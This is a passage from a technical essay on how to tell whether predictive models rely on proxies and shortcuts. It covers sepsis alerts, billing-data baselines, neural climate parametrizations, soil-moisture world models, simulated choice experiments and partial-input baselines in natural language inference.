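The scores barely drop, so most of version 2's performance does not depend on these orders. But the new model explains only part of the improvement over the 2024 study. On the same encounters, version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 before the sepsis criteria were met, compared with 0.62 in the 2024 study, so the patients or the definition of sepsis must also have made the task easier. Version 2 still beat version 1 at every site, both before the criteria were met and before the first order.

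Moving the prediction earlier can't remove doctors' suspicion of sepsis from the label. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as a sepsis case only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would count as healthy, and a model that flagged that patient would be marked wrong. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts which patients doctors will treat for sepsis, and is a poor measure of how well it finds those they miss.

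Doctors were also seeing the alerts during the study. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture, the alert comes before the order, and the culture then helps the patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate accuracy, but they found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, and all four systems were already using version 1 alerts before then.

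The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Version 2 is unreliable for them. They made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the model would have given staff no usable warning about them.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem of live alerts by using scores that staff couldn't see. They tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they compared the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis with the highest score over the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The average AUROC fell to 0.62 when they evaluated the model every hour, using each patient's highest score from the past two hours to predict sepsis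 within the next eight.

Tuttle and colleagues attribute much of this gap to how the first method selects scores. It does not count false alarms more than eight hours before sepsis, and patients without sepsis often had short stays (a median of 4.7 hours), which left little time for a high score. In the Michigan data from 2018 to 2020, patients without sepsis had longer records before the cut than patients with sepsis, so taking the highest score can bias a result in either direction.

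The hourly method is also a harder test, because the warning must come at the right time. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon, and Tuttle and colleagues cite a locally trained version that reached 0.84 over eight hours. Local training may explain the difference, but the studies also differ in their patients and in how they combined the predictions. The hourly test did not exclude data recorded after the first order, so it doesn't show how version 2 without local training performs before doctors become suspicious.

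Most published results are still for the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's models scored lower in outside tests than in the company's own. In a statement to the reporter Anuja Vaidya, Epic replied that most of those tests covered first-generation models, and pointed to the study at four health systems.

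### Predicting from the bill

If nobody knows when suspicion began, an evaluator can run a proxy-only baseline on the orders instead. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, built one from billing data for 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. The bills listed what staff had done, such as a chest X-ray or two troponin tests (used to check for a heart attack), but not the results.

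The models received the charges from the day of admission, along with demographic and provider details. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared them with published models that used the full record of the first 24 hours, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The last column applies the formula for a proxy-only baseline, with chance performance set at 0.5.

| Task | AUROC, charges | AUROC, full record | Share reproduced |
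|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |

The comparison is loose because the published models used data from only two hospitals and 216,221 patients. The charges models had data on far more patients but much less information about each. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., the first day lasted half an hour.

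Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues infer that important elements of full-record models reflect clinicians' expertise, but the scores alone don't establish this. Doctors order tests because of a patient's condition, so orders and measurements are partly redundant, and a full-record model could reach 0.95 mainly from the measurements. The result does show that an AUROC of 0.89 for hospital deaths is no evidence that a model has learned anything from a patient's physiology. To support that claim, a developer would need to beat the charges model on the same patients and show that the gain comes from measurements.

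### Controlling for how often doctors test

In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (November 2026), Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues directly measured the contribution of testing patterns. They trained a neural network on 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 cancer patients at a Munich hospital. The network used 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within two years.

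They limited what the network could learn from doctors' choices. They gave it only 39 routine tests, which staff usually order as fixed panels, and averaged repeat tests from the same day. A second network filled in all the missing values, so the first network's input didn't show which tests a doctor had ordered. The input still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were.

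A model given only such counts and time spans had a mean AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full network. By the formula used for the billing data, testing patterns alone reproduce 64% of the network's performance above chance, even after these precautions. The actual results add the remaining 0.085 of AUROC.

When the researchers mixed up which test was which, the AUROC fell to 0.57. They conclude that the network relies on the values of specific tests and not on how often doctors ordered them. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret. Mixing up the tests left the measurement days unchanged, and those days alone give an AUROC of about 0.649. Either the network makes little use of them, or the scrambled values distorted its predictions, as shuffled inputs often do.

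Lübberstedt and colleagues also applied a washout, which leaves the prediction time unchanged but discards complications that follow too soon, because the last tests before the prediction may have been part of the diagnosis. With a gap of 90 days, the AUROC for deaths was practically unchanged (0.696 against 0.697). For the other seven groups of complications, it fell by 0.030 to 0.062. A washout needs no record of when suspicion began, which makes it useful for diseases that develop slowly.

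It also changes the mix of patients. With a 180-day gap, only 41–51% of the positive cases remained for several groups, including infections and heart disease. Some of the discarded patients had later complications that the network could legitimately have predicted. Of the kidney disease cases removed by the 90-day gap, 42% had a further kidney event after the gap.

### Faster treatment from a repeated suspicion

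A model that only flags what a clinician already suspects may still help the patient. In 47% of the Michigan sepsis cases, the first sign of suspicion was a lactate test. An alert after that order gives the doctor no new information, but it could prompt a busy team to start antibiotics or bring in a colleague who hasn't seen the patient.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of the first version of the Epic model, reported in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth in Cleveland showed the alerts for 285 emergency patients and silenced them for 313 others. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 hours without. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. Tarabichi argues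 that the useful question is how well a physician does with the model, while a validation study tests only the model.

The trial compared care with and without alerts, so its result holds regardless of where the model got its information. But it covered only one emergency department, so the benefit may not extend to other settings. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

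*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports a larger benefit on weaker evidence. After one health system made the alerts visible to clinicians, 1.21% of inpatients died of any cause, a third fewer than the 1.82% that models trained on earlier data had predicted. Sepsis contributes to about a third of US hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to account for the difference. Other changes in care or in the mix of patients probably contributed.

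Faster treatment is a good reason to use a model, but it isn't evidence that the model finds patients whom doctors would have missed, which was the purpose Epic stated in 2021. A model that depends on doctors' suspicion tends to give those patients low scores. It can also mislead the doctor whose suspicion raised the score. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and gets a normal result. The doctor may rule the condition out, while the model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, the records no longer resemble those the model was trained on.

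## Checking the estimated state in physical models

Physical scientists can rerun simulations of the systems they study under different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the doctor's suspicion. They can put a trained model inside a simulation and see whether the two together behave like the real system. They can also train the model on simulated data, hide part of the simulated world from it, and compare its estimate of the hidden part with the truth.

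### A convection network that crashed the simulation

Global climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are typically 25 to 200 km wide, too coarse to show individual storm clouds. A component called a parametrization estimates how much those clouds heat and dry each column of air. In *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019) trained a neural network to make this estimate. Their data came from 80 days of a simulated ocean-covered planet on a 4 km grid, averaged over boxes 160 km wide. The network took the temperature and humidity at each height, the sea surface temperature and the incoming sunlight as inputs, and predicted the heating and moistening at each height.

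The network predicted both well offline, on recorded states of the atmosphere. They then coupled it to a coarse atmospheric model, so that its predictions affected its next inputs, much as in closed-loop driving. Extremely wet storms the size of a single grid box appeared in the tropics, and the simulation crashed after about six days.

To find the cause, Brenowitz and Bretherton computed the network's linear response, which is a table of derivatives:

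J_ij = ∂f_i / ∂x_j

Here x_j is the temperature or humidity at height *j*, and f_i is the predicted heating or moistening at height *i*. They compared this table with one that another researcher had obtained by disturbing a detailed cloud simulation. In that simulation, heating at a given height depended mainly on the air below, as expected of clouds that grow upwards. In the network, heating and drying at every height depended strongly on humidity near the 200-millibar level, roughly 12 km up. One extra gram of water per kilogram of air there increased the predicted drying at all lower heights by more than 10 grams per kilogram per day. Air that high normally holds far less than a gram, so ordinary fluctuations would have a smaller effect, but the predictions at lower heights still depend strongly on the air above when they should depend mainly on the air below.

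Humidity at this height counts as a consequence of the target on the sorting list. Storms carry water up there, and it disappears within about three hours, so its presence indicates current rain. Humidity passes the legitimacy test because a climate model has a humidity value at every height. It is also an excellent predictor as long as nothing acts on the prediction.

A simplified equation shows why coupling changes this. Let *h* be a small excess of humidity high up. Suppose the network responds with extra heating *a·h*, the heating makes air rise, and the rising air brings up more water at a rate *b* per unit of heating. If the excess would otherwise fade with a time constant τ, then

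dh/dt = (ab − 1/τ) h

In the detailed simulation, high humidity does not cause rain, so *a* is close to 0 and the excess fades. But the network has learned a positive *a* from the correlation between humidity and rain. If *ab* exceeds 1/τ, the excess grows exponentially until the simulation using the network crashes.

Brenowitz and Bretherton then trained a network without using humidity above the 450-millibar level (375 in another passage of the paper) or temperature above the 225-millibar level as inputs. Simulations with this network ran for up to 100 days without crashing. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing these inputs, because they also set the network's heating and moistening at those heights to zero, apart from a later bias correction.

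The stable simulation still had serious errors. Average net rainfall in the tropics became 40% too weak, and the overturning circulation that carries moist air towards the equator lost half its strength. The rainfall predicted by the network varied too little even when it received the true state of the air, so coupling was not the only cause. The new network halved the forecast errors in temperature and humidity, but only compared with a simulation that had no scheme for small clouds and crashed after nine days.

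### Removing humidity, temperature or both

The 2019 experiment removed two kinds of input together. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, examined them separately by connecting the table of derivatives to simplified equations for waves in the atmosphere. For a wave with wavenumber *k* (2π divided by the wavelength), these equations have the form

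dv/dt = T_k v

where *v* lists the disturbances in humidity, temperature and vertical speed at every height. Each eigenvalue λ of the matrix T_k describes one possible wave. Its real part is the growth rate, and −Im(λ)/*k* is the speed at which the wave travels. Brenowitz and colleagues associate crashes with growing waves that travel faster than 5 metres per second.

| Inputs kept from the upper atmosphere | Fastest growing wave (m/s) | Coupled simulation |
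|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 | Not run |
| Temperature only | 100 | Not run |
| Neither | 1 | Remained stable |

Removing only humidity, the input that the first study had blamed, didn't stop the fast-growing waves. An auditor who removed one input at a time would have concluded that neither input was responsible, as with the redundant speed readings. But the evidence for the two middle rows is indirect, because Brenowitz and colleagues produced them by zeroing entries in the table of derivatives, a test-time ablation of a linearised network. They didn't retrain the network without one input or run it in the full simulation.

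The remedy also failed on another network, which had learned from a different kind of climate simulation. This network still crashed after about three days, even without humidity and temperature from the upper atmosphere as inputs. It ran for longer when Brenowitz and colleagues added 20% random noise to 128 copies of the input and averaged the predictions, but every run with 15% noise or less ended within 21 days. They suspect that the network fitted its training data imperfectly. A crash shows that something is wrong with a coupled model, but it doesn't show that a shortcut is the cause.

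### Five stable years in a warmer climate

*Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (Germain, Balogh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the heating and moistening part of the deep convection scheme in a French global atmosphere model with two neural networks. One decides whether convection occurs in a column, and the other predicts its effects. The coupled simulations stayed stable for five years in the present climate and with the sea surface 4 °C warmer, although the networks were trained only on the present climate.

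These networks received humidity from all 50 levels of the model, including the upper atmosphere, so this input doesn't always cause a crash. Their task was probably easier because Germain and colleagues trained them to copy an existing scheme, which calculates its output from the state of the air. Brenowitz and Bretherton had to infer heating and moistening from changes between snapshots three hours apart, in which cause and effect are hard to separate. Germain and colleagues also replaced only one component, and they warn that stability isn't guaranteed if networks replace other components.

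The networks received humidity either as the total amount of water in the air or as relative humidity, which is the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold. The choice made no difference offline in the present climate. In the coupled simulation of the warmer climate, the error in the rainfall pattern was 0.976 mm per day with total water and 0.845 with relative humidity. Warmer air can hold more water, so total water goes beyond the range in the training data, while relative humidity stays in much the same range. However, total water gave better results for reflected sunlight.

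An ablation in the present climate could not have predicted this difference, because the networks also received temperature and surface pressure, which let them largely convert one measure of humidity into the other. The two versions therefore had nearly the same information but extrapolated differently.

### Soil moisture in a simulated world

Estimating soil moisture is a typical state-estimation problem, because satellites can't observe it directly. NASA's SMAP satellite records microwaves that the ground emits, and NASA's CYGNSS satellites record navigation signals that the ground reflects. Both signals depend on how wet the soil is, but also on plants and the roughness of the surface. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called LandWM on such readings from the southern Great Plains of the United States.

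LandWM tracks five stores of water in each 9 km cell, including the water in the top 5 cm of soil. Rain fills the stores, while evaporation and runoff empty them. Physical formulas, with small learned corrections, convert the stored water into predicted satellite readings. Training compares these predictions with the actual readings, so the model never receives a measurement of soil moisture.

LandWM limits or excludes several proxies that could act as shortcuts. CYGNSS computes its signal-quality figures from the same reflected signal as the reflection strength, so together with the viewing geometry they explain 96% of the variance in that strength. LandWM can use these figures to update its state after a reading but not to predict that reading. It also doesn't receive the season, or ground temperatures from other land models, which already reflect an estimate of the soil's condition.

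Rain is harder to deal with because it is a legitimate input and it wets the soil. A model could track soil moisture fairly well by adding up recent rain and letting the total decay over time, without learning anything from the satellites. Li and colleagues therefore built a rain-history baseline, a linear regression that takes as inputs rain over periods from six hours to 30 days, evaporation and fixed maps of the land.

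They first compared the models in a twin experiment, in which researchers simulate a world and give a model only the observations that real instruments would have made. They simulated three years of soil moisture, using rules for infiltration and drainage that differed from LandWM's. The table shows correlations with the simulated truth in ten-day forecasts. "Direct" uses the model's own store of surface water, and "probe" uses a linear regression from the model's internal state to the true soil moisture. The rain-history baseline is also a linear regression to the true soil moisture. A lower loss means better predictions of the SMAP readings.

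| Model | Loss | Soil moisture, direct | Soil moisture, probe | Effect of rain, direct | Effect of rain, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LandWM | 3.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Learned sensor formulas | 3.95 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network instead of water balance | 3.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Both replacements | 3.86 | −0.10 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.99 |
| LandWM trained without rain | 6.44 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
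| Rain-history baseline | – | – | 0.75 | – | 0.79 |

The first four models predict the satellite readings about equally well, but only two of them have a surface water store that behaves like soil moisture. The other two also contain information about soil moisture, but recovering it requires a probe trained on the true values. A user with only satellite data could not train that probe and could not tell from the loss which models needed it.

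The rain-history baseline reaches a correlation of 0.75, so a correlation of 0.84 is not by itself strong evidence of state estimation, even when the true state is known. Using satellite readings during the test raised LandWM's correlation by only 0.015, presumably because the simulated rain data were exact.

The last two columns come from a test that is only possible in simulation. Li and colleagues deleted all rain after the last satellite reading and reran the simulated world from its true state at that point. The difference between this run and the original is the true effect of the rain, which each model had to predict. LandWM overestimated the effect by about 8%, while the rain-history baseline underestimated it by about 35%. The baseline was also much worse than LandWM at ranking places by how quickly they dried out, with a rank correlation of 0.40 against 0.97. But the baseline is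 linear and soil fills and drains nonlinearly, so a more flexible model of rain history might have come closer.

A twin experiment is informative only to the extent that its simulated world is realistic. Here LandWM had an advantage because it interpreted the simulated readings with the same formulas that produced them. Li and colleagues therefore built two more worlds, one with different sensor formulas and one with sideways water flow and irrigation that the model got no information about. The direct correlation was still 0.81 in the first and 0.78 in the second. With the different formulas, LandWM still tracked changes in soil moisture but got their size wrong, because it overestimated the effect of rain by 25%.

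### The same model on real soil

At 28 stations with sensors in the ground, LandWM's median correlation with measured soil moisture was 0.82 in 2024, compared with 0.79 for the rain-history baseline, which was fitted to each station's own measurements. To distinguish the two models, Li and colleagues looked for natural cue conflicts, days when the satellite-based rain estimate that both models receive disagreed with the station's rain gauge. The table gives the median change in the share of the soil's volume that is water.

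| Rain estimate | Cases | Soil sensor | Rain-history baseline | LandWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10 mm of rain | 36 | +0.052 | −0.001 | +0.009 |
| Reported at least 10 mm that didn't fall | 54 | −0.003 | +0.037 | +0.030 |

LandWM was closer to the sensor readings than the baseline was in 26 to 28 of the 36 missed storms, depending on the training run, and in 31 to 36 of the 54 false ones, so it does get information from the satellites. But its median response to a missed storm was about a sixth of the real change, and it responded to most of the false storms. When the satellite readings and the rain estimate disagreed, it mainly followed the rain estimate. Some of the storms may have fallen between satellite passes, when the model had no reading to correct it.

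In another test, Li and colleagues withheld one satellite system at a time. The correlation was 0.82 with both systems or SMAP alone, and 0.80 with CYGNSS alone. The model had already trained on missing readings, with each system withheld at random 20% of the time. These results show that the estimate doesn't depend on one particular sensor, but they reveal little about how much the satellites contribute, because a ten-day forecast from rain and other weather data, without new satellite readings, also reached 0.80. Retraining the model without rain was more informative. It still reached 0.76 with satellite readings and other weather data, so it can estimate soil moisture fairly well without the proxy.

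Li and colleagues also added artificial storms. When 20 to 50 mm of rain fell on a station's cell alone, LandWM's soil moisture rose by 0.128, close to the 0.108 that sensors recorded after natural storms of that size. The version with a recurrent network barely responded (0.002). When the same rain fell on the whole region, the recurrent version rose by 0.112 and LandWM by only 0.035. Real storms cover many cells, so the regional test is more realistic, and LandWM's response there is about a third of the rise that sensors recorded.

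LandWM's water balance ensures that no rain disappears, but a network determines how much soaks in and how much runs off. The network's inputs include the neighbouring cells, and it has learned to send more water to runoff when they are wet too. The recurrent version had learned that only regional rain wets the soil, which was almost always true in its training data. Each model handled one kind of storm correctly, so testing it only on that kind would not have revealed its error.

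### Reading a table of predictor sensitivities

Most studies in Earth science have neither a coupled run nor a known truth. They often report a table of how much the score changes when researchers add or remove each input, and these tables are easy to misread.

In the Gulf Stream study by Ismaili and colleagues, how much moisture improved the predictions depended on when they added it, as it did for vertical speed. Adding moisture directly to winds, temperature and surface pressure greatly improved the predictions of heat and moisture transport. When they added it after the horizontal changes in temperature and wind, only the predictions of moisture transport improved noticeably. A table showing only one order would misrepresent how much moisture matters.

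Vertical speed is a special case because it appears in the definition of the target. If ω is the vertical speed, φ the quantity that the air carries (such as heat), and a bar marks the average over a coarse grid box, the target is

flux = \overline{ωφ} − ω̄ φ̄

For heat, moisture and momentum, the network receives both averages in the second term, but it can't calculate the target from them because the first term depends on variations within the box. Appearing in the formula is therefore not enough to put vertical speed in the first row of the sorting list. Ismaili and colleagues advise against using vertical speed in a coupled model, where its values would differ from those in training. They haven't run their network inside a climate model, so its stability there is untested.

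An input calculated from other data raises a different problem. In *Deep-Learned Observation Operators for Artificial Intelligence Weather Forecasting Models*, Lieberman, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the difference between a satellite's microwave readings and those that a physical model simulates from a weather forecast. One input was surface emissivity, a measure of how strongly the ground emits microwaves. A weather data system calculates it from soil, snow, vegetation and other surface data.

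| Inputs | Error (K) |
|---|---|
| Emissivity and cloud data | 0.952 |
| Emissivity, no cloud data | 1.078 |
| Cloud data, no emissivity | 1.253 |
| Cloud data and the ingredients of emissivity | 1.140 |
| Neither emissivity nor cloud data | 1.394 |

Replacing emissivity with nine of the variables used to calculate it recovered only 38% of the performance lost by leaving it out. The list of variables may be incomplete, or the network may not have learned the calculation. Emissivity may also contain part of the answer, since the physical model presumably uses the same values to simulate the readings. That would be acceptable if the network were meant as a fast copy of the physical model, but the result would then be weak evidence that a network can infer the properties of the ground without being given them.

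This table includes the removal of both inputs together, which shows how much they overlap. Removing cloud data alone adds 0.126 K to the error and removing emissivity alone adds 0.301 K, a total of 0.427 K. Removing both adds 0.442 K, so the two inputs overlap very little. These figures are averages, and the effect differs between surfaces. Under clear skies, removing emissivity raises the error by 80% over all surfaces but by only 11% over the ocean.

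A comparison that swaps a whole group of inputs avoids the problem of redundancy but can't show which input in the group matters. In *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm*, Anirudh, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026) pretrained a network on five fields other than rainfall: humidity, two wind components, the height of a pressure level, and outgoing longwave radiation, the heat that escapes to space. They then froze the network and trained a second part to forecast monsoon rain from its output. An identical network pretrained on rainfall alone had a 36% higher forecast error (7.52 against 5.54 mm per day).

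Anirudh and colleagues take this kind of transfer as evidence that the network has learned physical structure rather than shortcuts. But high storm clouds block outgoing heat, so this field is a close proxy for heavy rain, and a network that had mainly learned to predict the field could produce the same result. The second part also receives the last five days of rainfall, so the forecasts don't depend only on the pretrained network.

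## What an ablation can and cannot show about what a model learned

Anirudh and colleagues used a lower forecast error to draw a conclusion about what their network had learned. Whether such an inference is sound depends on the exact conclusion. Evaluators use baselines and ablations to support four different claims, and strong evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | In the driving audit |
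|---|---|---|
| The proxy is enough for the score | Proxy-only baseline | Ego-MLP matched camera-based planners without images |
| This model relies on the proxy | Changing the proxy in the trained model, for instance in a cue conflict | False speed readings ruined VAD's plans |
| A model of this kind could do the task without the proxy | Retraining without it | BEV-Planner had an error of 0.55 m without ego status |
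| The process that produced the data depends on the proxy | An experiment on that process | Nobody experimented on the human drivers |

The last claim is the easiest to make by mistake. VAD's plans hardly changed when its images were blank, but the people who drove the recorded routes were watching the road. VAD could imitate them without images because the car's motion already reflected what they had seen.

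*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction for Shapley values. It argues that the right way to calculate them depends on whether the explanation should describe the model or the data. A lender explaining a refused loan has to describe its model, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease wants to learn about the data.

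### Simulated choices with a known cause

Psychologists train networks to predict people's choices, hoping to learn how people choose. With real people, nobody can check the conclusions against the true process, so Xie simulated participants whose decision rule was known and ran both kinds of ablation on networks that had learned to predict their choices.

The participants performed a bandit task, a repeated choice between options with uncertain rewards, named after slot machines. In the main version there were four options, and their average rewards drifted over 200 trials. A participant kept an estimate *Q* of each option's value and, after receiving a reward *r*, updated the estimate for the chosen option:

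Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here α is the participant's learning rate. The next choice depended on a weighted sum for each option:

score = w × (standardised value) + (1 − w) × (habit)

The habit term favoured or penalised repeating the last choice. Participants took the option with the highest score 90% of the time and otherwise picked one of the four at random. At *w* = 1, habit had no effect, so choices depended only on rewards and this randomness.

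Xie trained a GRU (a recurrent network), a small Transformer and the pretrained 70-billion-parameter language model LLaMA to predict the next choice from past choices and rewards. Xie measured error by log loss, which is −ln of the probability that a network gave to the actual choice, in nats. Guessing among four options gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.386.

At *w* = 1, LLaMA had a loss of 0.392 when trained with rewards and 0.475 when trained without them, so past choices alone gave it 92% of its improvement over guessing. But participants had made those choices in response to rewards. A participant who keeps returning to one option has probably been getting good rewards from it, so the choices carry much of the same information as the rewards. The networks trained without rewards also beat four simple rules, such as repeating the last choice with a fixed probability. Xie leaves open whether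 these networks had inferred the rewards or found other regularities.

For the test-time ablation, Xie kept the trained networks and replaced each participant's rewards with another participant's complete reward sequence, leaving the record of choices unchanged. Xie then made the same replacement for the true decision rule.

| Predictor, at *w* = 1 | Loss with the participant's own rewards | Increase with another participant's rewards |
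|---|---|---|
| True decision rule | 0.356 | 2.067 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.194 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 |

The true rule gives one option a probability of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025, so its loss is 3.69 nats whenever the participant chose one of the others. Its total loss of 2.423 with the wrong rewards means that, in about 65% of trials, it gave the highest probability to an option the participant did not choose. The networks presumably kept using the choices, which were still correct.

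Only rewards guided the participants' choices, but a researcher who saw only the Transformer's increase of 0.084 might conclude that the participants hardly cared about them. LLaMA's small loss from retraining could lead to the same mistake. Neither kind of ablation supports a conclusion about how the participants made their choices.

Choosing the most accurate model does not solve the problem. Xie also fitted a simple learning rule to all participants' choices at once. It predicted worse than the networks, with a loss of 0.556, but its reaction to the wrong rewards was closer to that of the true rule. Xie measured this with a response error:

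response error = average of ½ Σ |Δp − Δo|

Δp is the change in the probability that the model gives to an option, Δo is the change under the true rule, and the sum runs over the options. The simple rule's response error was 0.407, and the networks' errors ranged from 0.501 to 0.592. In a second task, where participants explored a grid of 25 options with related rewards, LLaMA did better than the simple rule on both prediction and response. A model can therefore predict accurately and respond faithfully, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other.

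A large effect can mislead too. When Xie deleted the rewards from the input, the Transformer's loss rose by 0.257 even at *w* = 0, where rewards had no influence on the choices. The network probably reacted to the shift in position of all the later entries in the sequence. Even for the true rule, the effect depends on the edit. In a separate set of simulated participants, replacing the rewards with another participant's raised the rule's loss by 2.060, while replacing them with a constant 50 raised it by 1.043.

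These simulations show that the inference does not hold in general, but they do not establish that rewards guided any real group of people. The figure of 2.067 is not the effect of giving the participants different rewards, because different rewards would also have changed their later choices. Xie recommends trying an ablation on simulated data from a known process before using it to draw conclusions about human data, much as the twin experiment did for soil moisture.

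Simpler data can produce the same errors, as Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. Suppose a model's prediction is the difference between two identical inputs that are unrelated to the target. The prediction is always 0, but shuffling one input raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so an irrelevant input looks important. A relevant input can also look unimportant. Suppose one input determines the target's average and another determines only how widely the target varies around it. The best model for squared error predicts the average and ignores the second input, so shuffling that input doesn't change the error, although the target depends on it.

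### Shortcuts that a partial input misses

Researchers have argued about these distinctions longest in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, the premises are image captions, and paid workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. Because of the workers' habits, words like "sleeping" and "no" are more common in contradictions in such datasets, so a model can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Language researchers call a proxy-only baseline of this kind, a model that receives only the hypothesis, a partial-input baseline.

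A dataset may still contain a shortcut even if such a baseline fails. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with two altered versions of SNLI. In one version, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance because the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model with the full input can read the label from the premise.

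A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so in the other version they split the answer between the two sentences. Each sentence received a code word:

| Label | Code words in premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A and B, C and D, or E and F |
| Contradiction | A and F, C and B, or E and D |
| Neutral | A and D, C and F, or E and B |

Every code word occurs once with each label, so one code word alone does not predict the label, but any pair determines it. Testing each input separately would miss this shortcut.

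Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI data. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the classifier had got wrong with the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The correct label is "contradiction", probably because people in captions that mention a camera are often smiling at it.

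Feng and colleagues count all of this gain as an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That is too strict for some of their own examples, since "train" is a reasonable clue when the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. Their artificial datasets prove the general point more convincingly than the 15% does.

### Models that can ignore the premise

Even if a partial-input baseline succeeds, a model given the full input may still use all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their model, RoBERTa, scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone.

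They selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this because she was walking the ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old answer and be wrong. They edited 300 SNLI examples this way, and another 300 from a related task in which a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

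RoBERTa, which had not trained on any edited examples, got 73% of the SNLI edits and about 75% of the others right. The word-counting model scored 16% and 24.3%, so the edits had not simply replaced one giveaway word with another. This is good evidence that RoBERTa used the premise. But the title's "they don't" is too strong, because accuracy was only 42% when the correct label changed from neutral to entailment, and the study covers a single model. Srikanth and Rudinger more carefully call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which can show that a model might be ignoring the context but can't prove that it is.

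Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a larger test that needs no hand-written edits. They replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random, which nearly always makes the pair neutral, and counted how often a model changed its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Models changed their answer in 97–100% of cases on RTE, a small inference dataset, but in only 47–82% on MNLI, a larger dataset with a strong hypothesis-only baseline.

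However, the strength of the proxy-only baseline did not reliably predict how much the full models relied on the proxy. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, models that saw only part of the input also did very well, but models given the full input changed their answer at least 97% of the time when the researchers swapped part of it.

The low figures on MNLI may also have arisen because the models didn't know what to answer, having rarely seen two unrelated sentences in training. T5-large changed its answer in 71.5% of cases. After Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to its training data, it did so in 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. A model that always ignored the premise could not have reached that accuracy, since the best hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%. T5-large therefore evidently used the premise even before the extra training, at least for many examples. A high figure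 isn't conclusive either, because a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would also pass.

Language models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly from the options alone. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, collected 820 questions in pairs that share the same two options but have opposite answers, so the options alone don't reveal the answer. Twelve models ranked almost the same on these questions as on the original ones (a rank correlation of about 0.9), which makes it unlikely that the leading models owed their rank to the options. But the ranking would also stay the same if all twelve relied on the options to the same degree, so the test can't rule out that their scores were inflated.

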